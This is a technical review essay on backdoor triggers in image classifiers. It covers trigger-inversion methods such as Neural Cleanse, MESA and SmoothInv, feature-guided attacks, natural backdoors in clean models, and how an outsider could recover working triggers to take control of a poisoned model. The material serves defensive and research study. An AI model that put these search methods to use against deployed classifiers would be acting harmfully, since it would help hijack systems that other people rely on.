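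This variety explains why defending against one recovered trigger was unstable. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which cover all 512 possible ones when rotations, reflections and colour swaps count as the same. For each pattern, they recovered a single trigger, retrained the model to ignore it, and tested the original trigger again. Over ten runs per pattern, the original's ASR after retraining ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. For some patterns the repair worked every time, while for others the result depended on which trigger the search found. Retraining on many triggers drawn from MESA reduced the original's ASR to between 1.2% and 5.9%, with an average of 3.4%. Retraining on the original itself, which a defender would not normally have, reduced it to an average of 2.4%.

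Qiao and colleagues judged each repair only by whether the original trigger still worked, so other triggers may have survived. MESA also needs more information than Neural Cleanse. It requires the weights, some test images (they used 8,000) and the approximate size of the trigger, which an outsider would have to guess. A 3-by-3 colour patch has only 27 values, so there is much less space to map than for a typical ImageNet trigger.

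### Searching from a single image

Sun and Kolter reduced the number of clean images to one. Their method, SmoothInv, adds a change p to the image x and searches a smoothed copy of the model:

min over p of: −log [ (1/N) · Σᵢ F(x + p + δᵢ)_t ], with ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

F_t is the probability of the target class and the δᵢ are random draws of noise. Sun and Kolter used 40 draws and 400 steps. The search limits the change with a fixed budget ε and uses no mask or size penalty. Every class gets the same budget, so comparing patch sizes would not reveal the target class. To identify it, they added the finished change to other clean images. Changes made for the target class usually worked on those images too, while changes made for other classes hardly did.

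A search that uses one image can easily find a change that works only on that image. When Sun and Kolter gave Neural Cleanse a single image, the average ASR of its triggers on their four models was between 0% and 16%. Attacking the model without smoothing gave 36% to 85%, and SmoothInv gave 88% to 99.5%. As described earlier, SmoothInv's triggers beat the original trigger mainly where the original was weak.

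They also found that the search worked better without a denoiser. The smoothed model then classified clean images less accurately, but it still responded to the trigger, which was what mattered for the search. Because an outsider no longer needs a second network, the search takes fewer resources.

The triggers found by the search resembled the planted ones to varying degrees. On a TrojAI model, the search painted a green region on the foreground object, matching the colour and placement of the planted polygon. For triggers of one and nine pixels, it produced high-contrast marks in the correct corner. On the HTBA model, it produced scattered spots in some of the colours of the original square. Sun and Kolter also ran the search on the nine-pixel model starting from a plain white image and a plain black one. Both gave triggers with an ASR of 100%, so an outsider would not have needed any photographs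 to find a trigger for that model.

An attacker who expects this search could train the model to label noisy images correctly even when they contain the trigger, so that smoothing hides the backdoor. Sun and Kolter tried this on the nine-pixel model. The original trigger's ASR fell from 99.29% to 92.60%, and the search still found triggers with an average ASR of 88.81%.

### Dropping the mask

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues traced many of Neural Cleanse's failures to the mask. Neural Cleanse multiplies the pattern by the mask, so where a mask value is close to zero, the pattern has almost no effect and the search gets almost no information about how to improve it. The search can then settle on a poor solution. It also tends to leave thousands of faint changes that look dispensable, but removing them lowers the ASR.

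Their method changes the pixels directly. Each pixel has one variable for brightening and another for darkening. The size of each change follows a tanh curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. One flat end is no change and the other is the maximum change, so the search tends to leave a pixel alone or change it a lot. A single curve from full darkening to full brightening would put "no change" on the steep part, where a value is unlikely to stay.

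The main results come from clean models and concern patterns that turn one class into another. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new method's patterns averaged an ASR of 78%, compared with 66% for Neural Cleanse. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the averages were 62% and 42%. The new patterns changed between 432 and 822 of the 50,176 pixels in the image, while those from Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000. Because none of these models had a planted trigger, the results are evidence that the search improved, but they don't test whether it can do better than an original attacker.

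The evidence on backdoored models is more limited. In two examples from TrojAI, the new search found triggers of 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 for Neural Cleanse. Across 300 TrojAI models, it raised an existing scanner's accuracy by 2 points, from close to 90%.

One test used four models whose planted trigger was a slight warp of the whole image. Neural Cleanse missed all four backdoors, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. Tao and colleagues' search found an unusually small pattern for the target class, which raised the indices to between 2.25 and 3.15. They think the models had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines. If so, a few painted pixels can have the same effect as a warp, and an outsider could trigger such a backdoor without knowing what kind of trigger the attacker used.

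The searcher needs the model's weights and a small set of clean images (50 to 100 in the tests on clean models), but doesn't need to know the trigger's size.

### Using a defender's tool to attack

An outsider can use the output of any of these searches without modification, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could do so with theirs. The attacker's task is also easier than the defender's, because an attacker can stop at the first pattern that works and can test it on a few images. To decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, a defender has to search every class and judge whether one result is abnormal. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse took an average of 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours for a full scan.

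How closely a recovered trigger resembles the original matters mostly to defenders, who want to disable the trigger that the original attacker will use. It matters little to an outsider, except that a small, solid patch is easier to print. Tao and colleagues found that shrinking the image to 96% of its size or rotating it by two degrees disabled most Neural Cleanse triggers on a clean ImageNet model. The triggers generated by their own method held up better. A faint pattern spread over half the image may therefore work in an uploaded file but fail when printed on a sticker.

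### What work from 2025 and 2026 has changed

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up the US intelligence research programme that produced the TrojAI models. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's contests to detect backdoors, especially as the models got larger. But inversion took a lot of computing, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods from one kind of model to another.

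The older methods do less well on newer attacks. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested updated versions of Neural Cleanse and MESA on triggers that break the usual assumptions, including a pattern of faint stripes over the whole image. On traffic signs with the stripes, Neural Cleanse identified only 10% of the backdoored classes, and its recovered triggers caused errors just 8% of the time. MESA identified 19%, but its triggers caused errors 74% of the time, so a method that detects backdoors poorly can still give an attacker working triggers. These comparisons need some caution, because the paper counts any wrong answer as a success, and its Neural Cleanse triggers worked 81% of the time on handwritten digits with an ordinary patch, well below what Wang and colleagues had reported.

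On face-recognition models, Neural Cleanse often produced the facial features of the target person instead of the trigger. These patterns still caused errors 99% of the time, which suggests that a recovered pattern can succeed without using the backdoor. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for changes that move an image away from its own class, rather than towards another. They also restricted the search to pixels where the suspect model reacts differently from a clean model. On one of the face backdoors, the result was about twice as close to the original trigger, with an average pixel difference of 0.07 compared with 0.15. But the searcher must first train a clean model for comparison, so this method takes more data and effort than the earlier ones.

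Researchers have also extended inversion to CLIP, a type of model that matches images with written descriptions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a search that uses unlabelled images unrelated to the model's task, so an outsider could collect them anywhere. The search looks for one faint change, at most 4/255 per pixel, that makes a chosen class score highest on every image.

*InverTune* (2025) applies the mask and pattern to CLIP and presents this as a way to reconstruct triggers that cover the whole image. It first predicts the target class by testing the model with a small adversarial patch. Experiments in *GARD* (2026) show that this step can fail. InverTune picked the right class when a local trigger was planted for the class "banana". When the researchers replaced that trigger with one covering the whole image, which worked 93.77% of the time, InverTune picked "screen" instead. A search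 that starts from the wrong class has little chance of finding the backdoor, however good its optimiser. Trying every class would avoid this error but would take more computation.

An outsider who already knows the target class may not need a specialised method. Abad and colleagues guide their search with the original trigger, which an outsider would not have, but they report that ordinary PGD aimed at the target class found alternative triggers with comparable success. These triggers are sample-specific, so the outsider does not get a patch that can be reused on other inputs.

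### Searching without the weights

Every search described so far follows gradients, so it needs the weights. Inspection methods for hosted models include B3D, which uses the probability of each class, and AEVA, which uses only the final label. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) asked how many queries a searcher needs when the service returns only a label. They counted any trigger as a success if its ASR reached a chosen threshold, whether or not it resembled the original.

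Guessing triggers at random can take millions of queries. Suppose one candidate trigger in a thousand works, and every candidate's attack success rate (ASR) is at least 10 percentage points above or below the threshold. By their formula, testing 3,689 random candidates on 630 images each, or about 2.3 million queries, is enough to succeed at least 95% of the time.

A searcher who chooses each query based on previous answers can do much better, but the improvement depends on the model. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of backdoored models in which every trigger has the same ASR and every query returns each label equally often across the family. With 48 possible models in each family, the best strategy needs 5 queries in one and 15 in the other, and the gap widens as the families grow. If the service reveals only whether the answer was the target class, both families need 47 queries.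 Hwang and Seok confirmed the counts for the setting where the service returns labels on trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The searcher knows the target class, all the candidate triggers and every model that might be behind the service, far more than a real outsider would know. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how hard it would be to attack a commercial service. They do show that a trigger's ASR is a poor guide to how many queries an outsider would need to find it, and that even the wrong labels a service returns can speed up the search.

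## Why would planting one trigger make other triggers work?

A model small enough to check by hand shows how a search can find triggers that differ from the planted one. Suppose an image has only three pixels, each with a value between −1 and 1. The model multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds up the results, and outputs "airplane" if the total is above 1.8. The original attacker planted the pattern (1, 0.5, 1), which scores

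(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.0

An outsider who tries (1, −1, −1) gets 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, although two of the three pixels are different. The highest possible score is 3.5, from (1, −1, 1), which sets each pixel to the extreme that matches the sign of its weight.

Training only had to bring the total above 1.8 when the planted pattern was present. It did not teach the model to respond only to that pattern, and many others also bring the total above 1.8. If every value is equally likely, about 9.5% of random patterns work, and about 71% of those score higher than the planted one.

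The planted pattern is not the best possible trigger because the original attacker chose it before the weights were learned. Its second pixel is positive, but that pixel's weight turned out negative, perhaps because of the clean images. The outsider sees the finished weights and fits a pattern to them. This takes a single PGD step, since the gradient for each pixel is its weight.

Random guessing works one time in ten here only because there are so few pixels. With thousands of pixels, the positive and negative contributions of a random pattern mostly cancel, but matching the signs of the weights works as well as before.

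### What a linear model learns from a trigger

Flynn and colleagues worked out how much of a planted trigger ends up in a linear classifier's weights. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026), the two classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes some examples from the second class, adds αv to each and flips their labels. Here v is the trigger's direction and α its strength during training. With a squared-error loss, the average weights have the form

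θ = a · Rμ + b · Rv, with R = (λI + τC)⁻¹

The numbers a and b depend on the set-up, λ is the penalty on large weights, and τ is a positive constant. C is the covariance of the data, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. R shrinks the directions in which the data vary most.

The weights therefore don't usually point along v. The first term comes from the ordinary difference between the classes, and in the second term, R generally tilts v towards directions in which the data vary less. Among changes of a given ℓ2 size, the one along θ raises a linear score the most, so an outsider who can read θ can normally raise the score more than they would by using the planted direction. Flynn and colleagues do not discuss outsiders, but this follows from their formula. Part of the outsider's advantage also comes from the first term, which a clean model has too.

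They also proved that a stronger training trigger can leave a weaker mark. If v is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weights' average component along v is approximately

Aα / (B + Dα²)

where A, B and D are positive constants. With all three equal to 1, the component is 0.40 at α = 0.5, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.19 at α = 5. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to separate, so training needs little weight on it. The researchers saw the ASR rise and then fall in the same way in a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. An original attacker who doesn't test several strengths may therefore plant a weaker backdoor than necessary.

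The trigger's direction matters too. In the squared-error model, a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, found something similar without assuming a linear model. The best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest, because few clean examples there conflict with the backdoor. A patch of random colours is unlikely to match that direction. These results help explain why an outsider can find a trigger that works better than the original, but they are about which trigger to plant and don't cover which others will work afterwards.

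A theorem in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to answering that question. It applies to a linear classifier that has a planted patch P as its trigger and separates its original training images by a wide margin. An adversarial change to an image must then have at least a certain share of its length along P. Mu and colleagues conclude that the change is very similar to the trigger, which seems too strong. Their formula guarantees a share of at most about 0.38, which would allow an angle of 67.5 degrees between the change and the trigger. But for two random patterns the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the share is typically only about 0.02, so the theorem does show that an ordinary adversarial attack, made without knowledge of the trigger, changes the image partly in the trigger's direction.

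Deep networks also learn their own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) splits a trigger into a part that overlaps with a learned feature and a part that does not. The overlapping part acts through that feature and the rest acts through the model's final linear step, and both push the output in the same direction. If this is right, another pattern that supplies enough of either part should also work, but the paper's calculation covers only the planted trigger.

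### Many images, one region of features

Abad and colleagues give the fullest account of alternative triggers in deep networks. They argue that poisoned training creates a region of feature space that the final layer assigns to the target class, and that the original trigger moves images into it. Because the first stage of the network, φ, gives many different images similar features, other changes to an image should also be able to move it into that region. They compare this with a hash function, which also maps many inputs to few outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, but an ordinary backdoored network lacks this protection.

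The idea is plausible because φ in a ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to only 512 features. The network is roughly linear for very small changes, so at least 2,560 independent directions of change barely affect the features. Someone could change a triggered image slightly in any of these directions without disabling the backdoor. But the approximation fails for large changes, so a pattern unlike the original isn't guaranteed to work.

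To locate the region, Abad and colleagues estimate a backdoor direction, the average shift that the original trigger causes in the features. They take images that the model classifies correctly, stamp the trigger on copies of them, and average the features of each set:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

For example, if the clean images average (1, 4, 2) on three features and the triggered ones average (4, 0, 2), the difference is (3, −4, 0). Its length is 5, so d is (0.6, −0.8, 0). The trigger raises the first feature, lowers the second, and leaves the third unchanged. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) computes the same kind of average in a different family of image networks, and reports lower ASRs after using it to edit the models.

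Abad and colleagues then tested whether a shift along d is enough to activate the backdoor. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, and changed the features directly, without touching the images:

φ_α = φ(x) + α · s · d

Here s is the distance the trigger moves that image's features. (The printed formula omits s, but the paper's description requires it.) The model gave the target class an average probability of about 7% at α = 0. This rose to about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1, and stayed there up to α = 1.5. The probability varied a good deal from image to image when α was between 0.3 and 0.7.

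The test shows that the average direction works for individual images, so the trigger's effect does not depend on a different feature shift for each one. The smoothness of the curve is weaker evidence. These features feed directly into the final layer, so every class's score changes linearly with α, and any direction that favours the target class enough would give a similar curve. The test did not include moving the same images towards the average features of ordinary target-class images, so it can't distinguish a special backdoor region from the region where that class normally lies.

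*UNICORN* (2023), a paper on trigger inversion, also supports the idea of a shared region. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, the researchers held the activations linked to the trigger at their backdoor values and disturbed the others using 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target class 95.32% of the time. This suggests that the backdoor depends on a limited set of features, so an image can vary in every other respect and still set it off.

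Mu and colleagues made adversarial examples without using the trigger and compared their features with those of triggered images. On CIFAR-10 with a warping trigger, the average distance was 15.85 for examples made against the backdoored model and 48.13 for examples made against a clean model. With a blended trigger, the distances were 75.09 and 124.22. The label alone may explain part of the difference, since images that a model puts in the same class tend to have similar features. The backdoored models classified at least 40% of the examples made against them as the target class, although Abad and colleagues saw no such preference in their own untargeted attacks.

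### The feature-guided attack

Abad and colleagues next searched for images whose features move along d. Their feature-guided attack changes an image x to maximise

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the model's error on the target class t, so the first term favors images that the model classifies as t. The second term measures how far the image's features lie along the backdoor direction, and β sets its weight. The search uses PGD with this objective. In the main experiments, β was 1, and the attack took 200 steps of 2/255 each and changed each pixel value by at most 32/255 in total.

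The table gives the original trigger's ASR and then the feature-guided attack's, both in per cent. BadNets uses a white 3-by-3 patch, Blend mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images in each case.

| Dataset and network | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.30 → 99.78 | 83.98 → 99.53 | 60.29 → 100.0 |
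| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 98.23 → 99.34 | 87.08 → 99.76 | 63.80 → 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 94.79 → 96.32 | 81.17 → 94.19 | 53.91 → 98.66 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 95.41 → 96.22 | 90.74 → 95.27 | 55.14 → 99.68 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.64 → 89.48 | 88.00 → 97.52 | 86.82 → 96.30 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | 99.86 → 89.96 | 80.98 → 99.06 | 75.50 → 89.38 |

The new triggers did better than the original ones in 16 of the 18 cases. The two exceptions were the BadNets models on TinyImageNet, where the original trigger almost never failed. The largest gains came where the original trigger was weakest, as in the earlier studies. Results for a fourth attack, Input-Aware, were more mixed.

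The feature-guided attack has an advantage in these comparisons because it has 200 steps to fit a new pattern to each image, whereas BadNets and Blend use one fixed pattern for every image. The comparison with Blend is the fairest on the size of the pixel changes, because Blend can change a pixel value by up to 20% of its range and the new triggers by at most 12.5%. The new triggers outperformed Blend in all six comparisons.

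The new triggers are also no harder to see than the original patch. Abad and colleagues call them stealthy because their LPIPS score, a measure of visible difference, stays well below the level that people generally notice. But on the CIFAR-10 BadNets model, the original small white patch changes the picture less by two measures. Its LPIPS score was 0.018, compared with 0.127 for the new triggers. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the patch scored 0.942 and the new triggers 0.219.

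The second term of the objective rewards movement along d but does not require it, so an image could succeed mainly through the first term. The formula therefore does not support Abad and colleagues' claim that their attack ensures the use of the backdoor. They found that their images aligned with d more closely than those from plain PGD, especially at β = 10. But the success rates of the two methods were often similar, so the extra alignment was seldom necessary for the attack to work.

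### Is there a proof that alternative triggers exist?

Abad and colleagues write in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist and are "an inevitable consequence of backdoor training". The paper contains no theorem showing this. Its argument, in a section on interpretation, relies partly on assumptions and partly on the interpolation test.

Let dₓ be the shift that the original trigger causes in the features of image x, and let wₜ be the final layer's weights for the target class. The trigger then changes that class's score by

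wₜ · dₓ = vₜ (d · dₓ) + r

where vₜ is the component of wₜ along d, and r is the contribution from the rest of wₜ. Abad and colleagues assume that most shifts have a large component along d, which is reasonable because d is their average direction. They take from experiment that vₜ is large, and expect r to be small because the features have many dimensions. Under these conditions, the trigger raises the target class's score mainly through d, and any other change to the image that causes a similar shift will raise it too.

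This explains how an alternative trigger would work if there were one. The argument that one exists is that the network compresses its inputs, which should leave several ways to cause the same shift. But a network could compress its inputs heavily and still reach the backdoor region only from images that contain something close to the planted patch. Even if other routes exist, compression alone doesn't make them easy to find. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, compress their inputs, but it is hard to find two inputs with the same output.

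A weaker result does follow from their assumptions. They assume that a trigger is robust, meaning that most small changes to a triggered image leave it in the target class. Each of those changes produces an alternative trigger under their definition, which requires of the input only that it not match the original trigger exactly. So if the assumption holds, most slightly altered copies of the original must work. For patterns that look nothing like the original, the evidence is experimental.

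Their definition of the backdoor region also shifts, from some part of the feature space that the final layer assigns to the target class to all of that space. Under the later definition, the backdoor region includes normal photographs of airplanes and any adversarial example that the model labels an airplane. Clean models would then also have alternative triggers, and the existence of these triggers would not be evidence about backdoors. The earlier definition avoids this problem but gives no way to tell which part of the space belongs to the backdoor.

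### Finding the region without the original trigger

An outsider cannot run the feature-guided attack, because computing d requires the original trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* acknowledges that defenders face the same problem and calls prior knowledge of the trigger an unrealistic assumption. Abad and colleagues therefore show that other triggers exist for these models, but not that an outsider could find them this way. Plain PGD doesn't need the original trigger, but it doesn't reveal whether a successful image used the backdoor.

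*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) estimates the direction when the trigger is unknown. It compares the average features of clean and poisoned inputs, and measures how distorting the poisoned images shifts their features, assuming that distortion damages a trigger more than ordinary content. Someone running a service might be able to collect poisoned inputs during an attack, but an outsider with only the trained model has none.

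Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found a way to search for the region using only the weights and a small set of clean images. They first examined CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including patches, filters and warps. In each model, the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor took similar values on most triggered images. The researchers describe the region as

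H = { a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t }

where a is an image's features, m selects the relevant neurons, and t gives their values. The other neurons can do anything. A patch and a warp look quite different in an image, but both can meet a condition of this kind.

Their search trains a second network to transform clean images while adjusting m. It keeps the transformed images close to the originals, limits the number of selected neurons, and makes those neurons take nearly the same values on every transformed image. It then looks for neuron values that send other images to the target class. The method distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 93% across seven attacks and four datasets.

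This is better evidence for what an outsider could do, since the search never uses the original trigger. But the success rate it checks is measured by overwriting features inside the network. An outsider who can only submit images needs the transformed images themselves to work, and the detection accuracy doesn't measure how often they do.

An outsider might also need to find the target class first. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, reports that adding noise to a backdoored model's neurons makes it assign more and more images from every class to the target class, but that clean models do not behave this way. This suggests that an outsider may be able to identify the target class by adding noise, before finding a trigger.

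### Why moving the patch can disable it

Even if many patterns can activate a backdoor, a slightly altered copy of the original trigger often fails. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted a 3-by-3 black-and-grey square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images and then changed it at test time. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

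Changes to the whole image gave equally uneven results. With a black-and-white version of the square, flipping the image left to right reduced the ASR from 100% to about 1%, and shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edges reduced it to about 1.5%. But at the highest level of random noise, the trigger still worked every time, even though the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 36.4%. Changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left the ASR at 100%.

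The toy detector shows how both findings can be true. Lowering the first pixel of the planted pattern from 1 to 0.8 reduces its score from 2.0 to 1.6, so the pattern stops working. Shifting the pattern one place to the right, with the last value moving to the front, gives (1, 1, 0.5), which scores 1.25. Yet (1, −1, −1), which is much further from the original than either of these, scores 2.5. Whether a changed pattern works depends on its score, and its distance from the original is a poor guide to that score.

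Li and colleagues chose their changes without using the model, whereas Abad and colleagues used gradients to find changes that help. Some altered copies can fail even though other patterns succeed, and a random alteration won't necessarily be one that works. Random noise seems to do little harm because its effects largely cancel, while moving a patch removes the signal from where the model learned to detect it.

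The results for brightness also fit a model that responds to the strength of a signal, since a model that required an exact match would have rejected the brighter square too. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested an ordinary BadNets backdoor by keeping a 6-by-6 patch in place and altering its pixels. The backdoor's exclusivity score was 0% on CIFAR-10, meaning that some working versions of the patch differed from the original as much as the pixel range allowed, and 34% on TinyImageNet. A backdoor can thus depend closely on where its trigger appears but still work when the trigger looks very different.

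For an outsider, this means that a patch found in one position may fail in another, and that a search should include the changes an image will undergo before it reaches the model. The original attacker has the same problem. When Li and colleagues photographed printed images containing the trigger, the standard backdoor failed. They fixed this by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The BadNets trigger then worked 100% of the time under both changes, and it also worked in the photographs. Training the model to respond to more versions of the trigger made the trigger more reliable for the attacker, but it also gives an outsider more patterns to find.

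## Are these real backdoor triggers, or adversarial examples that any model has?

An outsider who makes a backdoored model label pandas as airplanes may have exploited either the backdoor that the original attacker planted or a weakness that the model would have had anyway. Models that nobody has poisoned also misclassify images optimised to fool them, and a single adversarial patch can work on many images. A high attack success rate (ASR) is therefore possible whether or not the outsider has found the backdoor.

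The distinction matters little to an outsider, who can take control with either kind of pattern, but it matters to Sun and colleagues' argument about what poisoning does to a model. If an outsider could control a clean model just as easily, the backdoor hasn't made the poisoned model any easier for outsiders to control. Sun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, because they cut their triggers out of adversarial examples.

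### The clean-model control

To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to run the same search on a matched clean model. That means the same network design, the same training data without the poison, and the same target class, perturbation budget, number of steps and number of attempts. The part of the result that the backdoor explains is then roughly

excess = ASR on the backdoored model − ASR on the clean model

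Suppose a search finds a trigger that makes a backdoored model classify 95% of panda images as airplanes. If the same search reaches 15% on the clean model, the excess is 80 percentage points and the backdoor clearly matters. If it reaches 90%, the excess is only 5 points, but the backdoor may still contribute, because 5 points is half of the largest possible excess. It therefore helps to divide the excess by its largest possible value, which is 100% minus the clean model's ASR.

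The comparison is most informative at budgets where the search still often fails on the clean model. With a large enough budget, a search can fool any model on nearly every image, so both rates approach 100% and the excess disappears even if there is a backdoor.

Stamping the original trigger on a clean model's inputs is a much weaker test than searching that model for triggers. It shows that the original pattern doesn't work without the backdoor, but not whether a search could find another pattern that does.

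### Hand-made patches on clean classifiers

Sun and colleagues repeated their procedure on clean ImageNet classifiers. They used the larger ℓ2 budget of 60, because the altered images showed no obvious pattern at 20. They then pasted the resulting patches onto test images and measured how often the classifier gave any wrong answer. The error rates were low, so they concluded that their attack does not break clean classifiers.

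Using error rate in place of ASR is mostly harmless, although they measure different things. In a five-class model tested on equal numbers of images from each class, a patch that sent every image to one class would cause an error rate of 80%, so a low error rate rules out such a patch. The results on two clean TrojAI models are less reassuring, because Sun and colleagues say only that these models still classified more than half of the patched images correctly, so the error rate could be almost 50%.

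A larger user study in the revised paper provides a better control. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, each judged 50 TrojAI models without being told which had backdoors. Two of the groups judged them by trying to build working triggers. Triggers built using adversarial examples of the smoothed model had an ASR of 97% on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones, compared with 80% and 5% for those built using ordinary adversarial examples. Patches cropped at random from the smoothed adversarial images reached only 8% and 3%.

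These participants had no reason to try less hard on the clean models, whereas researchers who know a model is clean might give up early. So the result is good evidence that cutting patches out of adversarial images works because of the backdoor. It doesn't show that clean models lack triggers, since a person with an image editor is less likely to find one than an optimiser that adjusts every pixel of a patch.

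### Clean models have triggers of their own

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, ran that stronger search. Several of them had also worked on the trigger inversion method that drops the mask. They downloaded 56 models that other people had trained in the normal way and looked for what they call natural backdoors, meaning fixed transformations that send most inputs to one class although nobody planted them. Their search minimises

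L( f(g(x)), t ) + λ · k · ( size / β )ᵇ

where g applies the candidate trigger, t is the target class and β is the largest size allowed. The constants λ and k set the weight of the second term. Because b is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply as the trigger approaches the limit. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than planted triggers of the same type.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. On a standard ImageNet network with a thousand classes, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to its target class. The patches that Sun and colleagues made were 30 by 30 pixels, nearly twice the area, and their ImageNet models had at most ten classes. An outsider can get a small, printable patch with an attack success rate above 90% from a model with no planted backdoor.

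On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the patches had an average ASR of 88.31% and a minimum of 75.89%. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target classes and report the best result for each model, so an outsider who wanted one particular class might do worse. The effect also occurs in text, where adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a clean sentiment classifier's answer about 90% of the time.

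In clean models, some types of trigger were much harder to find than others. Patterns blended faintly over the whole image worked 86.39% of the time on average, but warps worked only 31.50% of the time. Tao and colleagues suggest that clean models don't respond to warps because the twisted lines they produce rarely occur in real photographs. If so, an outsider who finds a warp that works 95% of the time has much better evidence of a planted backdoor than one who finds a patch that works equally well.

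Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them unchanged on five others with different designs. Most kept an attack success rate above 70%, and the weakest still worked on around half of the images. The researchers think models trained on the same data pick up the same superficial cues. Methods for removing planted backdoors also had little effect on natural ones. If a search finds a trigger in a repaired model, it may therefore have found a weakness that came from the clean data, which the repair was not designed to remove.

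Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. That supports Sun and colleagues' practical warning about outsiders, but it weakens the claim that poisoning is what allows outsiders to take control of a model.

### How much does the backdoor add?

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, report the most direct comparison of how hard the outsider's search is with and without a backdoor. Their attack adds one small, fixed change to the original trigger to revive a backdoor that someone has tried to remove. They ran it on repaired backdoored models and on clean ones, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives their success rates in per cent and the excess, calculated from those rates, in percentage points.

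| Network and data | With weights: clean → backdoored | Excess | With scores only: clean → backdoored | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 → 93.92 | 8.92 | 56.98 → 59.93 | 2.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 → 71.04 | 31.28 | 14.02 → 40.81 | 26.79 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 → 67.14 | 13.81 | 50.87 → 61.81 | 10.94 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 → 85.15 | 16.35 | 43.60 → 51.04 | 7.44 |
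| Average | 61.72 → 79.31 | 17.59 | 41.37 → 53.40 | 12.03 |

The attack succeeded more often on backdoored models than on clean ones in all eight comparisons. But on average, the success rate on clean models was more than three-quarters of the rate on backdoored ones. Someone who saw only the 93.92% success rate for CIFAR-10 would badly overestimate the backdoor's effect.

The small excess on CIFAR-10 is partly a ceiling effect. An attacker with the weights failed on only 15% of images with the clean ResNet-18, and the failure rate was 59% lower with the backdoored models. The reduction was 52% for both Tiny ImageNet and VGG-19, and 30% for traffic signs. By this measure, the backdoor matters about as much on CIFAR-10 as on Tiny ImageNet. But a ceiling can't explain the result for an attacker who sees only the scores. That attacker failed on 43% of images with the clean CIFAR-10 model, and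 the backdoor raised the success rate by fewer than three points.

These results don't settle the question for an outsider, because the search starts from the original trigger, which an outsider doesn't have. The backdoored models had also been through a repair, and retraining a network can change how easily it is fooled, so some of their higher attack success rate may come from the repair. Putting a clean model through the same repair would separate the two effects. Results also varied widely. The CIFAR-10 figure of 93.92% is an average over 42 combinations of backdoor and repair, and in one of them the attack reached only 21.78%, far below the clean model.

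### Aiming PGD at the target class

To test a search that an outsider could run, Abad and colleagues aimed ordinary PGD at the target class of their backdoored models, without using the original trigger. The table shows the ASR (%) on ResNet-18 at three budgets.

| Dataset | Backdoor | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 98.18 | 99.73 | 99.89 |
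| | Blend | 96.99 | 99.09 | 99.67 |
| | WaNet | 99.07 | 99.96 | 100.0 |
| | Input-Aware | 22.34 | 64.13 | 93.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 75.19 | 94.27 | 98.37 |
| | Blend | 72.90 | 89.06 | 95.48 |
| | WaNet | 83.05 | 96.47 | 99.17 |
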